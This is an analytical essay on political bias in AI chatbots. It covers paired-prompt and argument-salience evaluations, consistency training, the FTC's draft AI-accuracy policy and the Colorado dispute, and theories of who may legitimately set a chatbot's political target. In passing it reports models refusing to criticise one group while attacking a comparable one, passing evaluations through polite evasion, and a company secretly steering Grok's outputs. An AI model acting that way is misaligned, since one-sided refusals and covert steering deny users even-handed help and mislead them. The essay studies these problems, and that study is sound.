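Companies mostly have AI models grade the answers, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. According to Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 scores each answer separately for five kinds of biased technique and doesn't compare how helpful a model is to opposing sides. A grader might find nothing wrong with a harsh essay about one senator, or with a polite refusal to criticise another, and would see the favouritism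 only by reading them together.

Anthropic's November 2025 test measures even-handedness by sending a model matched requests from opposing political sides and having another AI model grade the replies. A model does badly if, for instance, it defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence. The test uses 1,350 paired prompts, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*. Anthropic released it a few months after President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) reports.

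eWeek's *Anthropic* lists the first results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The graders separately recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 28% of cases and Claude Opus 4.1 in 46%. A model can therefore score well on even-handedness by writing a one-sided essay for whoever asks, as long as it writes equally good ones for the other side.

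The graders have to judge what counts as equal treatment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes regrading a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 in place of Claude. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether someone would prefer GPT-5's grading or Claude's depends on whether they think a polite evasion is fair.

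By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its post of 14 October 2026 put Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result.

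The site also ran 36 pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company found between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. That is encouraging, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm the 99% figure, because a model that handled 92% of all possible pairs fairly would still get a perfect score about one time in 20.

Whoever writes a paired test has to decide which requests match. An essay for gun control and an essay for gun rights make an obvious pair. An essay arguing that vaccines are safe and one arguing that they are dangerous have the same form, but most doctors would not want a chatbot to put equal effort into both.

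### Counting left-wing and right-wing arguments

The Washington Post asked six models about 30 political questions directly, instead of requesting essays for a given side. It limited each answer to 30 words and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* covered the results on 24 June 2026.

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and gave an exclusively right-leaning answer only once. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. The test had so few questions that a single answer changes a model's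 score by about three points, but that can't account for the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

The test's 30-word limit makes one-sided answers more likely, because a model may have room for only one good argument. The Post therefore partly measured which argument each model chose when it couldn't fit two. That choice matters because many people read only the first sentence of an answer, but the test doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would leave out the other side in answers of its usual length.

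The Post also had to decide which positions belonged to the left and the right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Gemini was the only model to argue in favour, saying conquest could strengthen the economy, and it was scored as more balanced for doing so. But many conservatives oppose wars of conquest, so a model that argued only against them wasn't necessarily favouring the left.

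### How a model can pass one test and fail another

Anthropic's 99% and the Post's 43% are for different models. The Post tested Claude Opus 4.8, and the 99% belongs to the later 5.5 models, which may be better balanced. But the tests would probably disagree even about a single model. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired prompts on four of the models that the Post tested:

| Model | Even-handed on matched requests | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
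|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 40% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 differ by one point on one test and by 73 points on the other. Grok treated opposing requests much less equally than GPT-5.5 did, but gave half as many exclusively left-leaning answers in the Post's test.

One user might ask a model for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage, and another might ask for an essay against it. If the model writes both essays well, it passes the paired test. But when a third user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, the same model might argue for raising it. The paired test can't detect this lean because its prompts tell the model which side to argue. Another model might give both sides when asked an open question but refuse to write one of the essays.

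The paired test matters more to people who use a chatbot to draft speeches or articles, and the Post's test to people who ask it what to think. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Users more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. Those questions need accurate, complete summaries, which neither test examines directly.

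### How much emphasis each argument gets

An answer can include both sides and still favour one. The Post's method would record an answer as two-sided even if it gave 120 words to reasons for raising the minimum wage and only 40 to reasons against.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured this kind of emphasis. They used an existing collection of 28 debate topics, each with up to seven main arguments per side written by a professional debater. Eight models answered a neutral question on every topic five times at each of six lengths. Removing refusals left 6,645 answers. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified which of the listed arguments each answer made, which it mentioned only to reject, and how many words it gave them. Claude agreed with two human annotators about which arguments were present at least as well as the annotators agreed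 with each other.

All eight models emphasized socially libertarian arguments more than authoritarian ones, and economically left-wing arguments more than right-wing ones. This held for how many arguments they included, which ones they kept when space was short, and how much space they gave each. The list of arguments contained slightly more libertarian and left-wing ones, but that explained little of the lean in most cases. The one exception was Grok 4, whose choice of economic arguments was slightly less left-wing than the list.

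The order and tone of the arguments added to the effect. On average, 62.5% of answers on social topics opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of answers on economic topics opened with a left-wing one. The model was nearly five times as likely to reject the opening argument when it was authoritarian as when it was libertarian.

The study also helps explain the Post's results. Every model included fewer of the listed arguments as its word limit fell, and even at 1,000 words none included more than 58.4% of them. A model always has to choose which arguments to include, and a lean in its choices shows most clearly in a very short answer.

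The baseline is the debater's list, which counts every argument equally, so a model that gave more space to the better-supported of two arguments would appear to lean. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan acknowledge that their figures don't show whether the favoured arguments are sound or whether the lean is wrong. The economic results are less certain than the social ones because only nine of the topics had a clear economic left and right.

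### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can use a measure of neutrality as a training target, as Phan and colleagues did in May 2026. They targeted what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats comparable subjects differently. For example, GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when they asked it to attack Christianity. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, offered to criticise particular doctrines or movements, and stressed how varied Muslims are.

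Their test uses 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. For each pair, a model has to argue both for and against each subject. One AI judge scores *sentiment consistency* by comparing the replies against a list of 38 manipulative techniques, including presenting a group's most extreme members as typical. Another scores *helpfulness consistency* by rating how helpful each reply is. A model needs to do well on both, because it could score well on sentiment by being equally evasive about everything, or on helpfulness by writing propaganda for either side.

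The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading because the score averages individual replies. If a partly helpful reply counts as half, a model that fully helped one side and refused to help the other would score 50%, the same as a model that partly helped both. The score therefore measures how readily a model does what people ask, and can fail to detect favouritism.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of the training rewarded helpful replies. The other half worked on framing, in four steps:

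1. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on a topic.
2. Qwen writes its own answer.
3. Gemini places that answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning answer) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). A 3 earns the most.
4. The software multiplies the balance reward by a reward for helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Multiplying the two rewards stops the model from earning a high reward by dodging the question. If both run from 0 to 1, a perfectly balanced answer that says almost nothing might get 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, while a useful answer with a slight slant might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7.

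Training raised Qwen's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models that Phan and colleagues tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. They used GPT-5.5 to grade these results, so the gains don't just reflect Gemini's preferences. Qwen also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, which were not part of its training, and its preferences among US policies became more centrist. This is good evidence that developers can reduce unequal treatment cheaply, at least in single replies about American politics.

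The training defines balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning answer and a right-leaning one, both written by Gemini. If the left-leaning answers were mild and the right-leaning ones extreme, the midpoint would be well to the right, and Qwen would learn to treat it as neutral. Phan and colleagues checked for this problem in several models' sample answers before choosing Gemini, but they have not tried samples written by people.

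Choosing which subjects to pair also involves a judgement. The test treats Islam as the left-wing counterpart of Christianity, although many Muslims are conservative. A developer might want a chatbot to be more careful about attacks on a religious minority that faces more hostility, and the test would count that care as bias. Someone who thinks all religions should be equally open to criticism would also call it bias.

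Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's even-handedness instructions for Claude. These raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness by about as much, leaving the average of the two almost unchanged. The instructions achieved little by the researchers' standard, which penalises a model for hedging or declining to take the side a user asked for. A company that wanted its chatbot to be reserved about politics could conclude from the same two scores that the instructions had worked.

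## Whether accuracy can settle the matter

A developer who finds that every measure of balance can be disputed might aim for accuracy instead. Nobody seems likely to object to that, since people on the left and the right both say they want the truth. The FTC has proposed a similar approach, treating accuracy as what American consumers expect of an AI system unless a company tells them otherwise.

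### Facts, disputes and values

How much accuracy settles depends on the question:

| Question about the US federal minimum wage | Kind of question | What an accurate model can do |
|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Settled fact | Answer that it is $7.25 an hour |
| Would raising it to $15 reduce employment? | Disputed fact | Describe the evidence and how far economists agree |
| Should Congress raise it to $15? | Value | Supply relevant facts, which don't add up to a recommendation |

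A fact is disputed in this sense when people who have studied the evidence disagree about it. Human-caused global warming doesn't count as disputed, because climate scientists have settled the question, even though voters still argue about it.

Better evidence could one day settle how the minimum wage affects employment, but not what Congress should do. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and every economist agrees that, as a result, a million workers earn more and 10,000 have lost their jobs. If one voter thinks the law was worth it and another doesn't, neither has made a factual mistake.

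Many ordinary questions are partly about facts and partly about values. Someone who asks whether nuclear power is safe wants to know how often accidents happen, but "safe" also means that the risk is acceptable. A model can give the accident figures and leave the user to decide what risk to accept. Deciding when a disputed fact is settled also takes judgement, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be, as Rudner argued about scientific hypotheses. But most facts are not borderline cases, so this difficulty doesn't justify treating the shape of the Earth as an open question.

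### Choosing among true statements

After the state's new law, a chatbot could truthfully report either that a million people got a pay rise or that 10,000 people lost their jobs. A longer answer could include both, but readers would probably remember the result that came first and got more explanation. The wording matters too, since "only 1% of the affected workers lost their jobs" and "10,000 families lost a wage" could describe the same event. A fact-checker might find no error in any of these answers, even though some would help a campaign for the law and others would help a campaign against it.

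A developer can't solve this by requiring the model to tell the whole truth. The law may also have changed prices, working hours, profits and the number of people moving to the state, and no answer of a readable length could cover everything. Even when allowed 1,000 words, every model that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested left out many of the arguments on their list.

The user's question often narrows the choice. Someone who asks how many jobs the law eliminated should be told 10,000, and an answer about pay rises would evade the question. But someone who asks whether the law worked hasn't said what it was supposed to achieve. The model then has to select which results to include, and it can't do that by checking whether they are true.

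### False balance

An answer can also mislead through false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A chatbot asked whether childhood vaccines cause autism could write one paragraph on the studies that found no link and another of the same length on the beliefs of people who think there is one. Every sentence might be true, yet a reader could come away thinking that scientists are divided. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, observes that a model that gave false or fringe claims equal weight would seem more neutral but be less honest.

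A chatbot can avoid false balance by telling the reader how the evidence divides. It can still explain why some parents worry that vaccines cause autism, as long as it makes clear that large studies have looked for a link and not found one. The opposite mistake is to present an open question as settled. If economists were split 60 to 40 on whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce employment, an answer that gave only the majority's view would also be misleading.

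The charge of false balance concerns evidence, so it doesn't apply to pure questions of value. Whether a state should require vaccination before children can attend school depends partly on how to weigh parents' freedom against the safety of other people's children. A model that left out the argument from freedom because "the science is settled" would be treating a question of value as a question of fact. The claim that vaccines cause autism is still false when it comes up in this debate, so a good answer would give space to both values and correct the claim.

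### Training models to reward truth

If truth had no political side, training a model to prefer true statements might be expected to leave its politics alone. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested this on reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during reinforcement learning. They began with three existing reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave left-leaning statements higher scores on average, but people who rate answers may simply reward opinions they share. The researchers therefore built new reward models that were meant to reward only truth:

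1. They gathered four collections of true and false statements. One covered facts from Wikipedia, one covered science, one contained questions designed to trip up language models, and one held 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by AI models.
2. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on each collection to score true statements above false ones, which gave 12 combinations.
3. They had each trained model score 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo had written the pairs, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

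In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Larger models usually leaned further.

The researchers tried to rule out two simple explanations for the lean. One was that the supposedly neutral facts contained politics. They found political content in about 2% of the collection of trick questions and under 1% of the others, but the lean appeared even after they removed that content before training. The other was that true statements and left-leaning ones happened to share a style, such as using "not" less often. They tested this by training a simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, where style may well be the cause, but no clear match on the other three collections.

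The lean varied a good deal by topic. The table adds the study's overall estimate to its estimate for each topic, across all 12 combinations. A negative figure means left-leaning statements scored higher.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
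| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

These figures don't fit well with the idea that the models leaned left because the left is correct about science. Disputes over labour unions are mostly about interests and values, yet the models' lean was more than three times as large on unions as on climate change. The researchers had removed climate examples from the training facts, which may have reduced the lean on climate, but that wouldn't explain why the lean was largest on unions.

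Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest that the models may have picked up political associations in pretraining. Ceron and colleagues later found a left lean in Pythia's pretraining text, which makes that explanation more plausible. As a further control, researchers could train the same Pythia models to reward something unrelated to truth, such as politeness. If the models still leaned left, truth would probably not be the cause.

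Barmettler found that models' questionnaire positions did not predict their referendum votes, which is another reason for caution. Scores for isolated political statements may predict a chatbot's full answers just as poorly. The experiment does show that a model trained only on carefully checked facts can still end up with a political slant.

### Would an honest, harmless model lean left?

Hagendorff thinks such a slant is unavoidable and that developers should stop trying to remove it. The argument runs as follows:

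1. Developers train their models to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. In practice, being harmless means avoiding hate speech, harassment and exclusion, which are priorities of progressive politics.
3. Developers don't tell their models to honour loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
4. Being honest means following the best evidence and expert consensus, and denial of the evidence on climate change and vaccines is more common on the far right.
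5. A model that meets these aims will therefore lean left, and a developer who removes the lean will make the model less honest or more harmful.

The premise about harm is the easiest to dispute, because political opponents disagree about what harm is. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child thinks a chatbot does harm when it helps a user find a clinic, while someone who believes that women have a right to abortion thinks it does harm when it refuses. Both want a harmless model, but to build one a developer has to adopt some view of who can be harmed and how badly. If that view comes from one side of politics, the model will lean the same way.

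Hagendorff partly concedes this, saying that a conservative might want a neutral model to put tradition or patriotism first at times, even if that made it less harmless in the liberal sense. But developers wrote the list of aims and could add to it. The premises therefore support the narrower conclusion that models trained under today's guidelines will tend to lean left.

Hagendorff also cites research linking left-led governments with lower inequality, better public health and fewer international conflicts, and liberal individuals with more reflective thinking. These are correlations, and places that elect left-wing governments differ from others in many ways. Using them to show that a left-wing lean in models is good also requires a judgement about which outcomes matter most. Someone who ranks economic growth or national defence above equality could accept every finding and still prefer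 the right's record. Hagendorff ties the comparison to ethical theories that give priority to avoiding harm, but whether harm should have that priority is part of the dispute.

The premise about honesty is much stronger. A model shouldn't soften a true statement about vaccines because one party's supporters dislike it. But a party that has been right about some things can still be wrong about others. Green parties in Europe have campaigned against nuclear power for decades, and an honest model would have to tell their supporters that coal kills far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity. A model that checked each claim separately would sometimes favour the left and sometimes the right, and its overall lean would change whenever the parties changed their positions.

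Honesty can't justify a lean on questions of value either. In the *IssueBench* study, models' writing opposed the death penalty much more consistently than Democrats do. Evidence can show whether executions deter murder, but not whether a murderer deserves to die. A model can explain the case for execution without saying anything false, so a developer could require it to do so for balance without making it less honest.

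### The FTC's version of the accuracy view

The FTC's draft policy statement of 1 July 2026 is the fullest official version of the view that AI systems should aim for accuracy. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the agency to explain how federal law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both of the agency's commissioners voted to publish the draft.

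Their legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the consumer's decision. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) and the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) describe how the FTC applies this test:

1. *Companies promise the best output they can produce.* The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It adds that selling a tool for solving problems implies the same promise.
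2. *Consumers rely on the promise.* They expect accurate answers that serve their own goals, within the limits of the technology. The FTC cites a figure that users accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. *Secretly steering the system towards another goal breaks the promise.* One example is a company that trains its model to change factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices". Another is a company that has its model avoid politically sensitive topics without telling users. The motive makes no difference.
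4. *State law is no excuse.* If a state's law requires such steering, it conflicts with Section 5, and federal law probably overrides it. Lawyers call this preemption.

The FTC does not consider mistakes that come from the limits of the technology deceptive in themselves, although a company that exaggerated how rarely its model makes them could still face action. It also allows companies to block illegal content, prevent cyberattacks, and weigh accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance, and it allows users to ask for fiction.

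A company can also steer its model if it discloses this to users, but a line in the terms of service is not enough. The further the model departs from what people expect, the more prominent the disclosure must be. Steptoe notes that the draft gives little guidance on what disclosure would be adequate in practice.

The FTC's evidence about consumers is thin. According to PPC Land, the 90% figure comes from a Forbes column about Anthropic research. People may not check an answer because little depends on it, rather than because they trust the company's aims. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI. Both findings could be true, since people often use things they don't fully trust, but together they make it harder to say what a reasonable consumer expects.

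Another problem with the theory is that it concerns deliberate steering, so it would probably not cover a political lean that a model picked up by accident from its training text or raters. Yet a company that noticed such a lean and trained the model to be more balanced would be steering it deliberately. The FTC could reply that consumers already expect objectivity as well as accuracy, but it would then have to define objectivity, which raises the same difficulties as defining neutrality.

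### The conflict with Colorado

The FTC names only one example of a state law that could force companies to deceive, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original version aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", in which an automated decision unfairly disadvantages a protected group. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law itself compelled developers to discriminate, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement.

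In May Colorado's legislature replaced the law with Senate Bill 26-189, which focuses on disclosure and consumers' rights when automated systems help make decisions. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had repealed the original rules before the FTC made its proposal. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

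The FTC wrote in a footnote that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns" as the old one. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC's objection is that an AI company could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when its customers use its system. The company might then alter accurate outputs to protect itself.

The FTC's own remedy, disclosure, weakens its case for preemption. If a clear disclosure prevents deception, a company could adjust its outputs for Colorado, tell users so, and obey both laws. The law firms Steptoe and Spencer Fane both suggest this approach. Colorado's law would force a company to deceive people only if it also stopped the company from disclosing the adjustment. The FTC could argue instead that the state law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. Courts sometimes accept that kind of argument even where a company could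 comply with both laws. No court has yet ruled on either argument.

### What the commenters disputed

The FTC took public comments until 31 July, and civil-rights groups attacked the assumption that preventing discrimination makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee gives the example of a tenant-screening system that approves white applicants and rejects Black applicants in similar circumstances. Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 80 in each would pay their rent on time. If the system approves all 80 reliable white applicants but only 60 of the reliable Black applicants, a correction that approved the other 20 would make it fairer and more accurate. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* similarly rejects the idea that removing bias deceives consumers.

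The FTC's worry makes more sense when groups really differ in whatever the system predicts. In the earlier example of a nursing college, a model could equalise admissions only by making more mistakes. Debiasing can therefore either reduce or improve accuracy, and finding out which requires testing the particular system.

Testing for accuracy also requires deciding what the system should be accurate about. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The algorithm may have predicted well who would apply, but an employer who wanted the most qualified candidates would have called its results inaccurate.

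The Lawyers' Committee also complains that the FTC cites no documented case of a consumer being deceived because a company obeyed a civil-rights or AI law. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects similarly and denies that the agency has the authority to override state laws. The ACLU adds that consumers may reasonably expect an AI system to follow the law, including laws against discrimination. If so, a company that complied with Colorado's act would be doing what its customers expected. This seems fair for a hiring tool, but few people asking a chatbot a factual question would expect a state legislature to have influenced the answer.

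Free-speech groups worry more about regulation of chatbots than of hiring tools. The ACLU treats decisions about jobs and housing as conduct that governments may regulate, but compares a developer's choices about what its model should say to a newspaper's editorial decisions. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, objected that the draft doesn't explain how the First Amendment would allow the FTC to police such choices.

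Free-market groups had divided sympathies. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state laws would burden companies, which can't easily build a different model for each state. But it wants the agency to address that problem without "algorithmic speech policing" of its own. The Cato Institute argues that Colorado's law would violate developers' right to free speech. It also calls OpenAI's decision to make a model less flattering to users a "subjective editorial decision". That description is hard to reconcile with the FTC's theory, because if tuning a model is an editorial decision, companies aren't simply producing the most accurate output.

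The best case for the proposal concerns secrecy. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, says the proposal addresses a real problem, because people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when a system pursues goals they wouldn't expect. Sayyed thinks several parts of the draft rest on well-established law but others depart from the FTC's usual analysis. The think tank FDD, in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), also treats the integrity of AI systems as a matter of consumer protection. A supporter could add that the lack of documented victims proves little, since users can't see how a company has trained its model. Disclosure would also leave companies free to choose their own goals.

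xAI's edits to Grok show how hard the policy could be to apply. If the company rewrote the chatbot's system prompt in 2025 to promote its owner's opinions without telling users, the FTC's theory seems to cover that. But xAI could reply that Grok had leaned left before and that the edits made it more accurate. The FTC would then have to decide which of Grok's political answers were accurate, including answers to questions of value that have no accurate answer. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could also use the theory for opposite ends. It might, for example, hold that companies had implicitly promised fair treatment and deceived people by not providing it.

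The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. In a final policy statement, the agency would explain to companies how it intends to apply the existing ban on deception, but it would not create new legal duties.

### How far accuracy reaches

Accuracy can be extended beyond single sentences by borrowing from the law of deception, which covers half-truths, or true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. A chatbot that mentioned the million pay rises but not the 10,000 lost jobs could break this rule if the user had asked how the law affected workers. False balance could break it too, since it gives the reader a wrong impression of the evidence. A developer who adopted this broader standard would have good grounds for correcting many slanted answers, and people of any party could check the corrections against the evidence.

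But the standard still depends on what matters to the reader. Leaving out the job losses is misleading because nearly everyone who asks about the law would want to know about them. Leaving out the law's effect on restaurant profits might mislead an investor but not a cleaner, and a chatbot often has no information about which of them is asking.

Accuracy also doesn't settle what the chatbot should do after giving the facts. It could report both the pay rises and the job losses and then recommend the law, recommend repealing it, or stop there. All three answers can avoid false or misleading claims, so a developer who prefers one has to give some other reason, such as respect for users' independence or a belief about what low-paid workers are owed. The FTC's proposal might require the developer to tell users which policy it had chosen.

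## Legitimacy, and the claims of developers and users

A company that tells users which policy its chatbot follows may avoid deceiving them, but it still needs legitimacy, the right to choose that policy for them. A football referee has the right to award a penalty even when the decision is wrong, and a spectator whose better view shows that the tackle was fair has no right to overrule it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), theorists outside political philosophy often call a government legitimate if its citizens by and large accept it. Political philosophers mostly ask whether the government has the right to rule. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without objecting to OpenAI's rules, so those rules may already be legitimate in the sense of being accepted, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI has the right to make them.

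### Being right, being expert and being popular

A developer who claimed the right to set a target because the target is correct would persuade only people who already agreed with it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify "true" ones.

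The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that citizens need common decisions on some matters but disagree about what to decide. Giving power to whoever is right wouldn't solve this, because they would also disagree about who that was. Waldron therefore defends procedures that give each person an equal say. Citizens need a single speed limit for each road, for example, so they need some way to settle on a number. Chatbot users don't need a single answer to every political question, since the same software can answer a socialist and a libertarian differently, but they do need a way to settle whatever individual users can't change.

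Expertise doesn't give anyone the right to decide either. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2006), the philosopher David Estlund responded to the economist Bryan Caplan's view that economists should have more power over policy because they understood it better. Estlund called this the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He added in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that the question can have a good answer, but "because I know best" isn't one. In his view, expertise justifies power only if reasonable people in general could accept the claim to expertise.

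Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best is a much better reason for having power than belonging to the larger group. This is a good argument when outsiders can check who knows best. But Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, explain why moral questions can't be checked this way. A biopsy can show which of two dermatologists is right about whether a mole is cancerous, but no similar test could show whether a company's ethics staff are right about how a chatbot should discuss abortion.

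Popularity doesn't make a company's choice legitimate either. If a poll found that 80% of users liked how a chatbot handled abortion, the company would know its choice was popular, but users would not have authorised the company to make it. Similarly, even the best-liked politician in a country can't take office without winning an election, and 51% of the vote is enough to win.

### A developer who is right and tells nobody

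Imagine a company that chooses exactly the political target people would endorse if they had all the facts, unlimited time and no prejudices. Its chatbot answers the minimum wage question as well as any chatbot could. But the company doesn't reveal the target or how it chose it, ignores complaints and can change the target whenever it likes.

Someone could argue that the company has done nothing wrong, because its users get the best possible answers. Joseph Raz's theory of authority offers some support for this. It holds that a person normally has authority over people who would act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directions than by deciding alone. People who followed this chatbot's guidance might well make better decisions.

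The philosopher Stephen Darwall objected that a financial adviser has no right to demand obedience from a client, even if the client may do better by following the adviser's instructions. Raz also accepted that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well. For example, government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than the person would, but that wouldn't give them the right to do so. Forming a political opinion is plausibly another case.

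In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) defines one agent as having power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires, and the other can't do the same in return. By this definition, a chatbot can have power over its users even though, as a defender could object, it only answers questions and doesn't give orders. Lazar considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear examples of systems with such power.

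A chatbot's political influence can be tiny for each person but large overall. Suppose 10 million voters are evenly divided between two parties. If the chatbot's slant moved one in 200 of one party's voters to the other, the favoured party would win by 50,000 votes, though hardly anyone would have noticed an effect on their own opinions.

The silent company's users also can't tell that it has chosen well. If a rival ran an equally secretive chatbot that slightly favoured its owner's party, users would have no more reason to trust one company than the other. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that legitimacy requires publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to work out whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The silent company doesn't meet this requirement,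 however good its answers are.

Its users also depend on its continued goodwill. A tenant whose landlord may evict them at any moment is in a weak position, even if the landlord is kind and never does. The silent company could similarly appoint a new chief executive tomorrow and start favouring one party. Lazar points to Twitter, where the arrival of a new owner in 2022 showed how quickly the intentions of those who run a platform can change.

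The company might answer that people who reflected ideally would approve of its secrecy as well as its target. But they would have to approve of a rule that other companies could also follow. A rule that let any company act in secret when it was sure of its target would also cover companies that were sure but wrong, and outsiders could not tell which companies those were.

People can object to who made a decision without objecting to the decision itself. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple designed the system that phone apps used to warn people who had been near an infected person. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't help health workers trace contacts. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance and argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice.

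The silent company is still better than one that is secretive and wrong. Lazar accepts that enough good can outweigh objections to how someone uses power. Given a choice between this company and an open one with a badly slanted chatbot, people might reasonably prefer the silent company. But they would need to know that its chatbot was less slanted, and the company's silence has made that impossible.

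### Five criteria for setting a target

The silent company's faults suggest five criteria for judging anyone who sets a target for others.

| Criterion | What it requires | The silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reasons | Reasons that people with different values could accept | Such reasons exist, but nobody has heard them |
| Fair procedure | A way of deciding that gives due weight to everyone affected | Nobody outside can tell |
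| Publicity | Information about the target and how the company chose it | None |
| Contestability | A way to challenge decisions and get mistakes corrected | None |
| Limits on power | Something that stops the company from changing the target at will | None |

The requirement of acceptable reasons comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that free societies would always contain reasonable people with conflicting moral views. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) summarises his idea of public reason as the view that a constitution is justifiable only if everyone subject to it could accept it. A company that made its chatbot argue against divorce because scripture forbids it would be giving a reason that only some believers could accept. If it made the chatbot explain both sides because its users disagree about divorce, believers and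 atheists could both accept that reason.

Schuster and Kilov set a fairly low bar for acceptance. People need only some good reason to accept a decision, even if they also have reasons to reject it. Voters on the losing side of an election usually have such a reason, because they had a fair chance to win. Schuster and Kilov count a moral view as reasonable if it is coherent and compatible with basic liberal values such as tolerance. This criterion allows a company to disregard a demand that its chatbot call for the persecution of a religious minority, but it is not neutral between liberals and their opponents.

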